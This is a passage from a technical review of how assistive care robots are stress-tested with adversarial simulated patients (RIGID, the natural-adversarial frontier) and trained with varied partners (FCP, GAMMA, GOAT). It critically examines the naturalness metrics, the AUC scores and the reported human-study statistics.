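Suppose there are only two motions, a smooth lift and a jerk. The reference patient jerks 10% of the time and the adversary 30%. The jerk scores (0.3 − 0.1)/0.4 = 0.5 and the lift scores (0.7 − 0.9)/1.6 = −0.125. The divergence is 0.04/0.4 + 0.04/1.6 = 0.125. The ordinary chi-squared divergence between the adversary and the reference divides by the reference probability alone and would be 0.44.

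He et al. penalise their adversary with the average squared score over only the adversary's own motion, which is 0.086 in this example. They call this the chi-squared divergence, but the exact result has a second term. Omitting that term affects the number more than it affects the training because, with the discriminator held fixed, the term does not depend on what the adversary does.

The ideal discriminator's squared score also never exceeds 1, so an adversary faces only a limited penalty for a completely unfamiliar movement, whereas a penalty based on KL divergence has no upper limit.

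### The number on the published plots

The naturalness axis in the published plots shows the share of the adversary's motion that the discriminator classifies as reference motion, meaning motion that scores below zero. The plots do not show the divergence or the penalty.

This share does not reflect how unfamiliar the rest is. In the example above, 70% of the adversary's motion scores below zero. If the reference patient never jerked, the share would still be 70%, but the divergence would rise from 0.125 to 0.35.

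The zero line also has a less obvious meaning in practice. To stabilise training, He and colleagues gave the reference data a weight of 4 and the adversarial data a weight of 1. If these weights multiply the two terms of the loss, as is usual, the optimum becomes

D* = (p − 4q) / (p + 4q)

| Likelihood under the adversary, relative to the reference | Score with equal weights | Score with 4:1 weights |
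|---|---|---|
| One third | −0.50 | −0.85 |
| Equal | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Three times | 0.50 | −0.14 |
| Twenty times | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Absent from the reference | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A motion then counts as natural as long as the adversary produces it less than four times as often as the reference patient does. The weighting helps because, with equal weights, an adversary that copied the reference perfectly would score zero everywhere, and how natural it appeared would depend on training noise.

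These are the scores an ideal discriminator would give. The real discriminators learned from 40 simulated reference trajectories of 15 seconds each, or ten minutes in total. In each trajectory, a robot assisted the simulated patient it had trained with, and the itch was in the middle of either the forearm or the upper arm.

### What people were asked about naturalness

He and colleagues checked the measure with two small groups of people. In one check, 15 novices saw a reference trajectory beside two still images, one from an adversarial policy and the other from a real person using the simulator in virtual reality. The discriminator had rated the two motions about equally natural. The novices chose the image they thought matched the reference more closely, and the researchers found no large difference between the two, as they had hoped.

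In the other check, five novices saw 30 pairs of trajectories that were about equally harmful but had naturalness scores that differed by more than 0.3. They rated each trajectory from 0 to 7 on how closely it resembled the reference. The trajectories with higher naturalness scores got higher ratings.

Both results suggest that the score tracks visible similarity to the reference motion. Neither shows that the motion is natural in the everyday sense, because nobody asked the raters whether a real patient would move that way. The still images also hid speed and rhythm. Failing to find a difference among 15 people is weak evidence that none exists.

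Researchers who generate human motion for animation have asked people more directly. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) reports that a popular statistical distance between real and generated motion agrees poorly with viewers' judgements. It instead trains a network on people's choices of the best-looking motion from several options. *PP-Motion* (2025) finds that this network matches human perception well, but reports a large gap between what looks feasible to people and what physics allows. Viewers may also be biased in a way that matters for care robots, since someone who has rarely seen a person with severe spasticity might judge that person's movements unnatural.

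### Spasms, children and disabilities

Suppose a patient has a spasm in 1 of every 500 sessions and the reference recordings match that rate exactly. An adversarial patient who has the same spasm in every session makes it 500 times as likely, so with equal weights the spasm scores 499/501, or about 0.996. A movement no human could make would score almost the same. The discriminator compares frequencies, so it can't distinguish a movement that is rare in people from one that is impossible for them. A likelihood cut-off low enough to admit the spasm can distinguish them, because it lets the adversary repeat the spasm without penalty.

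He and colleagues count it as a natural failure when a small jerk of the patient's arm makes the robot flail, because such a jerk may well happen in daily life. That is plausible, but the discriminator gives little evidence for it, because the reference patient had learned to help the robot and had no reason to jerk. The movement probably scored well because it was small and its poses stayed close to ordinary ones.

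A discriminator that receives joint positions may score a child as unnatural because of size alone. Even if the child responds to the robot in the usual way, their shorter arms will put their hands and elbows in places where no adult's were in the training data. Using joint angles instead would remove much of this effect, so the result depends partly on which measurements the engineer chooses.

He and colleagues advise basing naturalness on the features that determine whether an interaction is dangerous. For the itch task, they list robot poses, velocities and contact forces. This choice could blur the distinction between how natural an interaction is and how harmful it is. If a slight human movement makes the robot flail, the robot's own motion will make the episode look unlike the reference set, and the episode would then seem less natural because the robot failed.

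A user whose disability is missing from the reference set scores close to +1 for any movement that reveals it. Adding a few recordings of similar people does not solve this. If 5% of the reference motion shows a tremor and the simulated user always has one, the tremor is 20 times as likely in the simulated motion as in the reference motion. It scores 0.90, or 0.67 with the 4:1 weights. Testers can avoid the problem by building a separate reference set for each group of users and comparing each simulated user with the set for their group.

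Measures of smoothness would also penalise the tremor, even without a reference set. According to *Human-Centric Intelligence in the Era of Foundation Models* (2026), they penalise high-frequency movement as a defect of generated motion. Such movement may be a defect in an animated film, but it is accurate when the motion is that of a patient with a tremor.

### Ordinary poses with odd timing

The discriminator of He and colleagues has no memory and scores each moment separately. A patient might repeatedly raise an arm towards the tool and lower it just before contact. Few people who wanted a scratch would do this, but every pose may appear about as often in the reference set, in which case the discriminator would not give a high score. If its inputs include velocities, it can detect an unusually fast movement but still not a strange order of events.

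People seem to notice the timing of movements. In *DisCoRD* (2024), participants ranked motions from three generators by naturalness. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.483 with an error measure based on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and 0.181 with a measure based on joint positions. Both figures exclude the 10% of samples on which participants distinguished least between the generators.

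The obvious remedy is to compare whole sequences. *A Survey on Human Interaction Motion Generation* (2025) describes maximum mean discrepancy, a measure that compares the average features of two sets of motions, over either single time steps or complete sequences. He et al. tried it in place of the discriminator. It did worse in some scenarios but found harmful behaviour that the discriminator-based search had missed, so they suggest using several measures together. They acknowledge that the failures they found mostly concern poses. They expect a measure with memory to reveal subtler failures but to make the adversary harder to train.

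### Resemblance to people or to a simulator

One objection is that "natural" in these experiments means only "similar to the simulator". The reference patient was trained jointly with a robot, so a high score shows that an adversary resembles one artificial patient. For example, the Jaco arm failed when people in virtual reality leaned forward, a movement that would have looked unnatural next to the original simulated people.

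He and colleagues accept that their measure is only as good as the simulated people it is based on, but say the method works with any reference data, including recordings of people helping each other or working with robots. They add that their simulated patients move reasonably, and that many care tasks have a standard form. To be dressed, for example, a person has to hold out an arm.

The reply about data is a convincing defence of the method, since ten minutes of recordings is a modest requirement that a hospital could meet with its own patients. But it doesn't change what the published scores measure, which is resemblance to simulated motion. The virtual reality sessions with real people can't settle the matter either, because participants first watched three examples of the reference interaction and were told to perform similar movements in their own way.

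The appeal to a standard form is weaker because not everyone can perform the standard movement. Someone who cannot extend an arm, for example, has to be dressed differently. A reference set built around the extended arm would classify that person's normal behaviour as unnatural, and engineers might then discount the failures that matter most to that person.

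## The natural-adversarial frontier

The natural-adversarial frontier is a curve that shows how badly an assistive agent can do with partners at each level of naturalness. In 2023, He et al. proposed it so that testers would not have to decide in advance how unusual a partner may be. They tested robots on the itch-scratching task by estimating the curve with RIGID, an algorithm that trains dozens of adversarial patients.

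### From one limit to a whole curve

Researchers who attack image classifiers usually limit how much an image can change, for example by capping the total change across all pixels. He et al. saw no obvious way to set an equivalent limit on a patient's movements. If the limit is too loose, the search returns patients who hide their arms, and almost any robot fails, but if it is too tight, the search returns patients much like those in training and may miss the interesting failures.

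For a single limit δ, the test is to find

min over π̃ of J(πᴿ, π̃), subject to D(π̃, πᴴ) ≤ δ

where πᴿ is the frozen robot, πᴴ is the reference patient, π̃ is the adversarial patient, and D is a divergence, which measures how differently the two patients behave. The solution is the most harmful patient within the limit.

To cover every limit, He and colleagues replaced δ with a price λ on unnaturalness. The standard method for turning a constraint into a penalty (Lagrange's) gives

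max over π̃ of [ −J(πᴿ, π̃) − λ · D(π̃, πᴴ) + λδ ]

The last term is the same for every patient, so it drops out and leaves

max over π̃ of [ −J(πᴿ, π̃) − λ · D(π̃, πᴴ) ]

When λ is 0, unnatural behaviour carries no penalty and the patient only tries to ruin the task. As λ grows, the patient moves more like the reference.

Training with a given λ solves the original problem for one particular divergence limit. Suppose it produces a patient with divergence d. If another patient with divergence d or less held the robot to a lower score, that patient would have a higher total, and training would have produced it instead. The first patient is therefore the most harmful one within the limit d. However, some limits may have no matching λ.

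Each trained patient becomes a point on a plot. The horizontal axis is naturalness, the share of the patient's motion that the discriminator classifies as reference motion. The vertical axis is adversarialness, the robot's negative reward rescaled as

a = (−J − 200) / 1200, cut off below 0 and above 1

A reward of −200 gives 0, −800 gives 0.5, and −1,400 or worse gives 1. He et al. chose the endpoints of −200 and −1,400 by performing both natural and disruptive movements in virtual reality. A patient is on the frontier if no other patient is more natural without being less harmful, or more harmful without being less natural.

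Some patients may fall inside the curve even if training worked perfectly, because training penalises the discriminator's squared score rather than the share of motion plotted on the horizontal axis.

### How RIGID works

RIGID builds the curve in six steps:

1. Choose a range for λ and pick values evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. He and colleagues used six values between 0.00001 and 10, so each is about 16 times the one before.
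2. For each λ, train an adversarial patient and a discriminator in alternation. The patient takes one reinforcement-learning step to raise the weighted objective. The discriminator then takes one step towards telling the patient's motion from the reference motion.
3. Run each trained patient with the robot and record its naturalness and adversarialness.
4. Sort the results by λ and find the two values between which naturalness rises most.
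5. Pick new values of λ between those two and repeat steps 2 to 4. He and colleagues stopped after three rounds.
6. Join the outermost points.

Steps 4 and 5 deal with a known weakness of weighted objectives. *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* (2009) warns that evenly spaced weights often give very unevenly spaced points on the front. He and colleagues saw the adversarial patient switch abruptly from one kind of motion to another as λ rose, with a jump in naturalness. Training noise also keeps naturalness from rising steadily, so the procedure compares the lowest and highest values within a sliding window, not just neighbouring values.

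A small invented example shows how the refinement works. Suppose the patient has three options, with harm and penalty both on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Patient's behaviour | Harm | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the arm | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Jerks the arm | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Copies the reference | 0 | 0 |

The patient maximises harm − λ × penalty. Hiding the arm is best when λ is below 0.8, jerking it is best between 0.8 and 1.2, and copying the reference is best above 1.2. The last two values of λ in the first round are about 0.63 and 10. The patient hides the arm at 0.63 and copies the reference at 10, so neither value produces the jerk. The next round uses 0.63, 1.1, 1.9, 3.3, 5.8 and 10, and the patient jerks the arm at 1.1.

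He and colleagues ran each round with three random seeds, for 3 × 6 × 3 = 54 training runs per curve. Each run simulates about half a million time steps and takes 12 core-hours, so one curve for one robot takes 648 core-hours, or 27 days on a single core. They suggest reducing this by fine-tuning every adversary from a common starting policy or by using quality-diversity search.

The method also needs a task in which an adversary can learn, and rare rewards may prevent that. For a new task, He and colleagues advise training one patient with no penalty and another with an overwhelming one. If the first doesn't defeat the robot or the second doesn't resemble the reference, something is wrong with the training, and the results for penalties in between would mean little.

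### One number for the curve

The area under the curve (AUC) reduces the frontier to a single score between 0 and 1, and a lower score means a more robust robot. Suppose the outermost points, written as (naturalness, adversarialness), are (0, 1.0), (0.4, 0.8), (0.8, 0.3) and (1.0, 0.1). Adding up the trapezoids between neighbouring points gives

0.4 × (1.0 + 0.8)/2 + 0.4 × (0.8 + 0.3)/2 + 0.2 × (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.36 + 0.22 + 0.04 = 0.62

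Very different robots can have the same area. Suppose robot A fails completely with patients whose naturalness is below 0.4 and does perfectly with everyone else, while robot B can lose 40% of the reward range with patients at any level of naturalness, including those who behave exactly like the reference. Both have an area of 0.4. A has the sharp drop that He et al. call ideal, and it would be the better robot for most users. But a user whose disability is missing from the reference set may have a naturalness below 0.4, and A could be useless or dangerous to that person. He et al. acknowledge that the area can hide outliers and recommend also looking at the full plot.

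The area also gives every level of naturalness the same weight. In the worked example, 0.36 of the 0.62, or 58%, comes from patients with naturalness below 0.4. Counting only the part above 0.4 would give 0 for robot A and 0.24 for robot B. This would bring back the arbitrary threshold the curve was meant to avoid, but testers could report both the full and partial areas.

Drawing straight lines between the points also adds some area. A patient at (0.8, 0.3) shows that a patient that natural can do that much harm, but doesn't show that any patient exists halfway to the next point. Counting only the harm that trained patients have demonstrated turns the curve into a staircase and reduces the area from 0.62 to 0.46. The straight lines are still justified if the same discriminator judges both policies, because a patient who followed one policy in half of the sessions and a neighbouring policy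 in the other half would then have an average reward and a share of natural motion exactly midway between the two.

Adversarialness measures lost reward, not regret, so even the best possible robot would have an area above zero, and areas are comparable only for the same task, reference set and reward range. Lost reward can also mislead a search, even among partners generated by a model of cooperative play. In an experiment in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, an adversary that looked for low scores instead of high regret mostly stayed with one group of poor partners, including one who stood still in a corner.

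### Failures of an apparently reliable robot

He and colleagues applied RIGID to robots that succeeded almost every time with the simulated patient they had trained with. Success meant useful contact in 25 of 100 time steps. They call these robots "vanilla RL", but the training weighted copying the robot that had originally learned alongside the patient ten times as heavily as reinforcement learning.

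RIGID found many failures at naturalness levels between 0.4 and 0.8, including some in which the robot hit the person's head. According to the project page, the natural failures are mostly in the top middle part of the curve, where patients cause a lot of harm while still moving much like the reference.

At a naturalness of 0.6, 40% of the patient's motion counts as unnatural, or six seconds of a 15-second session. The score does not show whether the robot failed during those six seconds or during the patient's ordinary movement, so an engineer has to watch the recording.

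Five novices also helped test whether high adversarialness looks dangerous. They saw 30 pairs of trajectories that were similar in naturalness but differed by more than 0.3 in adversarialness. For each trajectory, they rated from 0 to 7 how well the robot scratched the itch and how much danger it caused. The danger score minus the scratching score was higher for the more adversarial trajectories.

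This subtraction mixes failure with danger. A robot that scratches perfectly and safely scores 0 − 7 = −7. A robot that never moves scores 0 − 0 = 0, so it counts as seven points more dangerous even though it can't hurt anyone. The study shows that adversarialness tracks how badly people thought a session went, but the danger ratings alone would be better evidence about injuries.

### Nine people under the curve

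He et al. used two vanilla robots in virtual reality to test whether the curve encloses every failure a person could produce. Eight novices worked with the robots as ordinary users. An expert, one of the authors, then tried to make the robots collide with the simulated body. All nine people's behaviour fell under the curves. At the same level of naturalness, RIGID's patients did more harm than the people.

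This is good evidence that RIGID searches better than one expert working by hand. According to the project page, the expert could make the robots fail, but mostly with exaggerated movements. The evidence that the curve is complete is much weaker. Even if the eight novices were a random sample of users, a result of zero in eight is consistent with up to 31% of users doing something above the curve. The instruction to imitate the reference examples also kept the novices away from the behaviour most likely to fall outside the curve. And the search that used maximum mean discrepancy had already found failures that the original search missed.

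The comparison also cannot detect a curve that is too high. A curve fixed at 1.0 for every level of naturalness would lie above all nine people but contain no information about the robot. To rule out this error, researchers would have to check that people can perform the movements on the frontier and that the robot then fails. RIGID also trains a separate discriminator for each adversary, and the paper does not specify which one scored the volunteers.

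### Can a sweep of λ miss failures?

A weighted objective can miss part of a frontier no matter how many weights researchers try. In the three-patient example, suppose the jerk causes harm of 0.45 instead of 0.6. It is still on the frontier, because it is more natural than hiding the arm and more harmful than copying the reference. But hiding the arm is now best for every λ below 1, and copying the reference is best for every λ above 1. No value of λ selects the jerk, so a finer sweep around the jump at λ = 1 will not find it.

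*Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains that choosing weights amounts to choosing the slope of a straight line and sliding the line until it just touches the set of possible outcomes. Changing the slope lets the line touch every point on a front that bulges outwards, but only the two ends of a front that caves in. *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* found such dents in an existing test problem, though it notes that users of weighted sums had reported no trouble with them in numerical experiments.

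This objection has a reply in the case of reinforcement learning. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) relies on a result that the achievable average scores form a convex set when the policy can be any stationary one, meaning any rule that maps the current state to probabilities of actions. Weighted sums can then find the whole front. If RIGID's discriminator were fixed, its penalty would be another reward and the result would be relevant. But the discriminator changes during training and the patient's network may not find the best policy, so the guarantee is at most approximate.

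Even where the reply works, the curve still omits the jerk. A patient who hides the arm in half of the sessions and copies the reference in the other half has an average harm of 0.5 and an average penalty of 0.5. The jerk has the same penalty but a lower harm, 0.45, so it ranks below that patient. The curve would therefore be complete as a summary of averages but omit a failure that an engineer could fix, and finding such failures is one of RIGID's purposes.

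Minimising the larger of the two weighted costs, instead of their sum, avoids the problem. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) describes this method. If the costs are the penalty and the harm the patient fails to do, weighted equally, then hiding the arm and copying the reference each have a largest cost of 1. The jerk has a largest cost of 0.55, so this method selects the jerk.

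This rule is harder to use with reinforcement learning, because standard algorithms rely on rewards adding up over time, and a maximum does not. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) nevertheless got its best results on badly dented fronts with a smoothed version of the rule. This version requires the best achievable value of each objective, which the researchers estimated during training. Nobody appears to have tried it with adversarial patients.

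### Comparing training methods

He and colleagues used RIGID to compare the vanilla robot with robots from three other training methods. One, a population method based on work by Czempin and Gleave, trains a robot together with three simulated patients that start from different random seeds, then trains a new robot to help all three. PALM, from He and colleagues' 2022 work, infers a compact description of the patient from recent movement. The team trained it with itches anywhere on both arms, whereas the vanilla robot was trained with only two itch positions.

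The last method, Robust GT, trains the robot directly on failures that RIGID has found. The researchers first computed the vanilla robot's curve. From the adversarial patients with naturalness between 0.2 and 0.8, they picked by hand those with whom the robot earned the least reward. They then resumed training from the saved vanilla robot, with these patients making up 15% of its partners and the original simulated patient making up the rest. A robot can therefore learn from its failures before it meets a real patient.

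| Method | AUC (lower is better) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RL | 0.630 | 1.00 |
| Population method | 0.584 | 0.83 |
| PALM | 0.668 | 0.95 |
| Robust GT | 0.473 | 1.00 |

The population method lowered the area by 7%, but its success rate with simulated patients who behave naturally fell by 17 percentage points. That would be a poor trade-off for many users.

The paper states that existing robustness methods improve on vanilla RL, but PALM's area is 6% larger than the baseline's. It also describes PALM as trading performance for robustness, although PALM lost some of both on these figures. This may be because a robot that reads a patient's movements closely is also easier to mislead with movements. The wider range of itch positions may also have contributed by giving PALM a harder task to learn. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

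Robust GT reduced the area by 25% and kept a perfect success rate. This is stronger evidence than a retest on the same failures, because RIGID ran a new attack on the fine-tuned robot. In the wrestling and blocking games of Gleave and colleagues, for example, a retrained agent resisted the old adversary but lost to a new one. The area is still 0.473, so many failures remain possible.

However, the same kind of search supplied both the training partners and the test, so the results may overstate how well the method works. Nie, Mei and colleagues measured a similar effect in simulated driving (*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, 2025). They trained cars against dangerous traffic from different generators, then tested the cars on traffic from each other's generators. On traffic from a generator called CAT, the car trained with CAT crashed in 29.8%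 of cases and a car trained with rule-based traffic in 34.8%. On rule-based traffic, the CAT car crashed in 38.9% of cases and the other in 29.3%. Each car had the lowest crash rate on traffic from its own generator, although the gaps between some cars were small.

A fairer test of Robust GT would use failures from a source other than RIGID, such as hand-written edge cases or adversaries trained under a different naturalness measure. Testing it with human volunteers would be better still. The nine people in the virtual reality study worked only with the two vanilla robots, so there is no evidence yet that fine-tuning on RIGID's failures helps with real people.

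### The effect of random seeds

The two vanilla robots in the virtual-reality tests differed only in their random training seeds, but their frontiers differed enough for He and colleagues to consider one robot more robust than the other. The comparison of methods gives one area per method, with no measure of spread. If areas vary between seeds by 0.05, the population method's advantage of 0.046 could be due to chance. Robust GT's result is less likely to be due to chance because its reduction of 0.157 is larger, and because it started from a vanilla robot, so the two share some of the effect of that robot's seed.

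Randomness in the attack also affects the results. He and colleagues acknowledge that RIGID only approximates the frontier and that its results vary, and they recommend more iterations. But more runs can only move the outermost points outwards, so a robot that faces more runs will tend to look less robust. Comparisons therefore need the same number of runs for every robot.

Picking the outermost points also favours lucky measurements. If three adversarial patients are equally harmful and each measurement has a standard error of 0.05, the highest of the three measurements will on average be about 0.04 too high. Rerunning the frontier patients on new sessions and plotting only the new results would remove most of this bias with little extra work.

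Repeating the comparison with five robots per method would take 20 curves, or 12,960 core-hours. That is about 17 days on 32 cores, which is a lot for a student project but modest for a laboratory. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* plots standard errors over five seeds. In its study with 40 people, each agent was drawn at random from those trained with the five seeds, so the results did not depend on one agent that happened to train well.

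### Does the area predict performance with people?

He and colleagues say in their abstract that RIGID gives a measure of robustness "predictive of deployment performance". The direct evidence is that the expert found one vanilla robot easier to break, and it was the one with the larger area. Extending an arm was enough to send it into an unstable rotation. He and colleagues call this observation anecdotal. With only two robots, a random ordering would be right half the time. They also do not report that the expert was unaware of the curves while testing.

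*Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) describes a stronger test, although it varies a robot's surroundings rather than a partner's behaviour. The method edits camera images to imitate new conditions and predicts how far the robot's success rate will fall. The researchers then ran more than 500 trials on real hardware, varying twelve factors for two robot policies. The predicted and actual success rates differed by 0.1 on average for one policy and 0.19 for the other. The predictions were informative because some of the results were surprising. Changing the height of the table cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, whereas a person standing close to the table made little difference.

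RIGID does not predict a failure rate. Its curve shows the worst patient that the search found at each level of naturalness, and most real patients at that level will do less harm. A failure rate would also depend on how many real patients fall at each level, which researchers cannot learn from a simulated reference set. A more realistic test is whether the area under the curve ranks robots correctly. Researchers could compute the area for six robots, measure how often each robot fails with volunteers, and compare the two rankings. The rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in 720.

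### Later work

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have replicated RIGID or used it in a later study. Related papers have used parts of the idea, but not the curve. Ban and colleagues, including RIGID co-author Zackory Erickson, used a discriminator to score how realistic their simulated care recipients were. Recipients trained with rewards for both realism and variety scored 0.384 for realism, while those trained with the variety reward alone moved in more varied ways but scored 0.002. They did not train recipients to make the robot fail, and their paper does not cite RIGID.

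The closest relative comes from automated driving. Nie and colleagues also wanted every trade-off between harm and realism, but they avoided a separate training run for each one. They fine-tuned two copies of a pretrained traffic model, one mostly for causing collisions and the other mostly for realism. They then blended the two networks' parameters:

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ_realistic + α · θ_adversarial

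Moving α from 0 to 1 gives a continuous range of drivers without retraining. At three settings, from the most realistic to the most aggressive, the generated drivers hit a car that followed its recorded path in 16%, 50% and 76% of cases. The penalty for unrealistic behaviour was 0.33, 0.48 and 1.43. Realism fell slightly with the first increase in collisions and much more with the second, which testing at a single setting would not have shown.

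Blending two networks works best when both start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it. RIGID trains every adversary from scratch, so averaging two of its networks would probably produce nonsense. Fine-tuning them all from one base adversary, which He and colleagues suggest as a way to save time, would give them a common starting point.

Nie and colleagues also treat physical limits separately from realism. During training, a path that stays on the road always ranks above one that leaves it, however many collisions the second would cause. A similar rule for care robots could rank any movement a human body can make above any it cannot. This would prevent the discriminator from treating a rare spasm and an impossible movement as nearly the same, although the spasm would still count as unnatural if the reference recordings lacked it.

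## Training with varied and difficult partners

Fine-tuning on RIGID's failures widened a robot's training distribution after the robot had learned its task. Most robustness research aims to make the distribution wide from the start by training the agent with many different partners. The methods differ in where the partners come from and in whether the agent's weaknesses affect which partner it meets next. Nearly all the evidence comes from Overcooked.

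### The argument for variety

Suppose that partners come in a fixed number of kinds. Let wⱼ be the share of training that an agent spends with kind j, qⱼ the share of real users who belong to that kind, and Rⱼ the agent's regret with them. Regret is never negative, so

Σⱼ qⱼ Rⱼ ≤ C · Σⱼ wⱼ Rⱼ, where C is the largest value of qⱼ / wⱼ

The left side is the average regret with real users, and the sum on the right is the average regret in training.

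For example, half of all users might walk clockwise round a kitchen and half anticlockwise. If the agent practises only with clockwise partners, C is infinite, and good results in training don't guarantee good results with users. If it practises equally with both, C is 1. If half of its practice is then given to partners who behave like no real user, each real kind gets a quarter of the training and C rises to 2.

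Variety helps if the training partners include enough people like the real users and the agent learns to do well with them. These conditions can conflict, because a wider range of partners is harder to learn from.

### Populations of self-play agents

The simplest way to get a varied partner population is to train many self-play agents separately. Strouse and colleagues did this in 2021 and called the method fictitious co-play (FCP). They trained 32 agents that differed only in their random seeds, so that the agents would settle on different conventions. They saved each agent before training, when it had reached half of its final reward, and at the end, which gave them 96 partners of varying skill without extra training. They then froze these partners and trained a new agent with all of them, so that the new agent had to adapt to its partners.

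Training with unskilled partners mattered a great deal. Paired with a human proxy, FCP agents averaged 10.6 deliveries per game, but only 4.7 when the researchers left out the untrained and half-trained partners. Keeping those partners and also varying the partners' network designs brought no improvement, with an average of 9.9. Without the unskilled partners, varying the designs raised the average from 4.7 to 7.0, so one source of variety could partly replace another.

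In a study with 114 people, each of whom played 20 one-minute games, FCP agents scored higher than agents trained by self-play, in a co-trained population, or with a cloned human player (p < 0.001 for each). Participants also preferred the FCP agents. Two patterns in the recorded games may explain these results. People stood still much of the time, which a self-play agent's training partner seldom does but FCP's half-trained partners probably do often. People also used both cooking pots about equally, as FCP agents did, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

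The cloned player was a weak baseline. Strouse and colleagues trained it on half the data from five recordings per kitchen, whereas Carroll and colleagues had at least 12 recordings per kitchen. FCP's result therefore shows that a varied artificial population can beat a poor human model, but not whether it would beat a better one.

### Filling the gaps between partners

A population of 96 is still a finite list, and a real person may fall between its members. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, replaced the list with a generative model that can produce new partners without limit. Their method, GAMMA, works as follows:

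1. Record games between people or between simulated players. For each simulated population, the researchers recorded 100,000 games covering all pairings.
2. Train a variational autoencoder on the recordings. The encoder compresses one player's game into a code z of 16 numbers, and the decoder predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far.
3. Before each practice game, draw a new code at random and let the decoder play as that partner.
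4. Train the agent by reinforcement learning with these partners.

The autoencoder learns by maximising

E[ Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, game so far) ] − β · KL( q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I) )

where τ is the recorded game, q is the encoder's distribution over codes and N(0, I) is a standard normal distribution. The first term rewards accurate prediction. The second keeps the codes close to the normal distribution, so that a code drawn from it at random should give a sensible partner.

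When human recordings are available, the method can also focus on partners who resemble people. In this version, called human-adaptive GAMMA, the researchers encode the recordings, take the average code z̄, and draw practice partners from N(z̄, I). They also retrain the decoder on the recordings.

Liang and colleagues tested nine agents with 80 people in one-minute games. The games took place in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and a harder variant called Multi-strategy Counter, where players can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The table shows average scores with people. Agents marked "direct" practised with the original partners, and those marked "model" practised with partners from a generative model of them. MEP is a population method that rewards members for behaving differently from one another, and CoMeDi is the method that trains partners with incompatible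 conventions.

| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, model | Multi-strategy, direct | Multi-strategy, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP population | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi population | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP population | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human recordings | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |

The generative model raised the average score in seven of eight comparisons, and six of those gains were statistically significant. The exception was Multi-strategy Counter with human recordings, where the score fell, though not significantly (p = 0.07). A few dozen recordings may be too few to train a generative model from scratch.

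Human-adaptive GAMMA, which combined the MEP population with human recordings, had the highest average scores, 91.1 and 93.1. The paper's text reports leads of 60% and 43% over the most competitive baselines, but the scores in its table give leads of 20% and 9% over the best agent trained without a generative model. The 9% lead is not significant (p = 0.43).

These results also reverse the earlier ranking of FCP and cloned players. When paired with people, agents trained with a clone scored about twice as much as FCP agents in one kitchen and two and a half times as much in the other. Liang and colleagues had more human data than Strouse and colleagues and a smaller FCP population, with 24 partners compared with 96. Either difference could explain the reversal, so neither study settles whether artificial populations are better than human data.

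Adding human data also carries a risk. In an earlier round of tests with people, the version with only its decoder retrained scored 103.8 in Multi-strategy Counter, while the version with its whole autoencoder retrained scored 34.1. The researchers attribute the failure to overfitting on too few recordings. They later found that a stronger KL penalty largely fixed it, but they checked this only in simulation.

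### Searching a frozen model for difficult partners

GAMMA draws codes at random, so an agent may spend much of its training with partners it can already help. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* describes GOAT, which trains an adversary to choose the codes. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a random code z. The adversary, a small neural network, turns it into a new code z′.
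2. Give z′ to the frozen decoder, which then plays as partner πᴾ.
3. Let the partner play one game with a copy of itself and another with the agent πᴿ.
4. Estimate the agent's regret as J(πᴾ, πᴾ) − J(πᴿ, πᴾ).
5. Update the adversary to raise this number and the agent to lower it.

The agent can lower the estimate only by scoring more with the partner, since the first term does not depend on the agent. Once the agent has learned to work well with that partner, the adversary gains nothing by choosing it and switches to another. Plots of the chosen codes show the adversary concentrating on one region, then moving to another, so the agent meets a changing series of difficult partners.

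The choice of regret as the adversary's objective matters even with a frozen model. Suppose one partner scores 100 with a copy of itself and 60 with the agent. Another partner stands in a corner, so it scores 0 with a copy of itself and 10 with the agent, which cooks alone. An adversary that minimises the agent's score picks the partner in the corner, but one that maximises regret picks the first partner, because regret is 40 with the first and −10 with the second.

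The score-minimising adversary that settled on partners like the one in the corner described earlier also trained a worse agent than GOAT did in Multi-strategy Counter. The test used a human proxy, so it does not show how large the difference would be with people. It does show that freezing the model is not enough to ensure useful partners. The model's training data contained games between all pairings of simulated players. Some pairs probably could not work together, so the data may have included idle behaviour.

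The formula for regret places no limit on how unusual a code can be, but the implementation adds a small penalty for codes that stray from the normal distribution and sets hard limits on their average and spread. The limit on the average may be loose, since the published settings list a scale of 60 for it, while a value drawn from a standard normal distribution rarely exceeds 3.

In the human study, 40 participants each played one game with each of six agents. In Multi-strategy Counter, GOAT scored 38% more than the previous best method, GAMMA trained on an MEP population. In Counter Circuit, their scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.35). The researchers suggest that both were close to the best possible score there, which is doubtful because human-adaptive GAMMA scored 12% more than the same version of GAMMA in that kitchen in the 2024 study. GOAT's study did not include human-adaptive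 GAMMA.

The reported p-values are also too small to be credible. For GOAT against CoMeDi in Multi-strategy Counter, the paper reports 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁸¹. With 40 people and one score per person, a t-test could give a p-value that small only if the averages were hundreds of standard deviations apart. The analysis probably treated many observations from each person as independent, which would make the 38% less certain than it looks. In Yang and colleagues' later study with people, GOAT's lead over GAMMA was only about 4%.

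GOAT's estimate of regret would also be hard to use in physical care. It requires the partner to play with a copy of itself, which is possible when two cooks have the same abilities, but a patient can't take the robot's place. Researchers would instead have to train a separate robot policy for each simulated patient to find out what score was achievable.

### Making new partners during training

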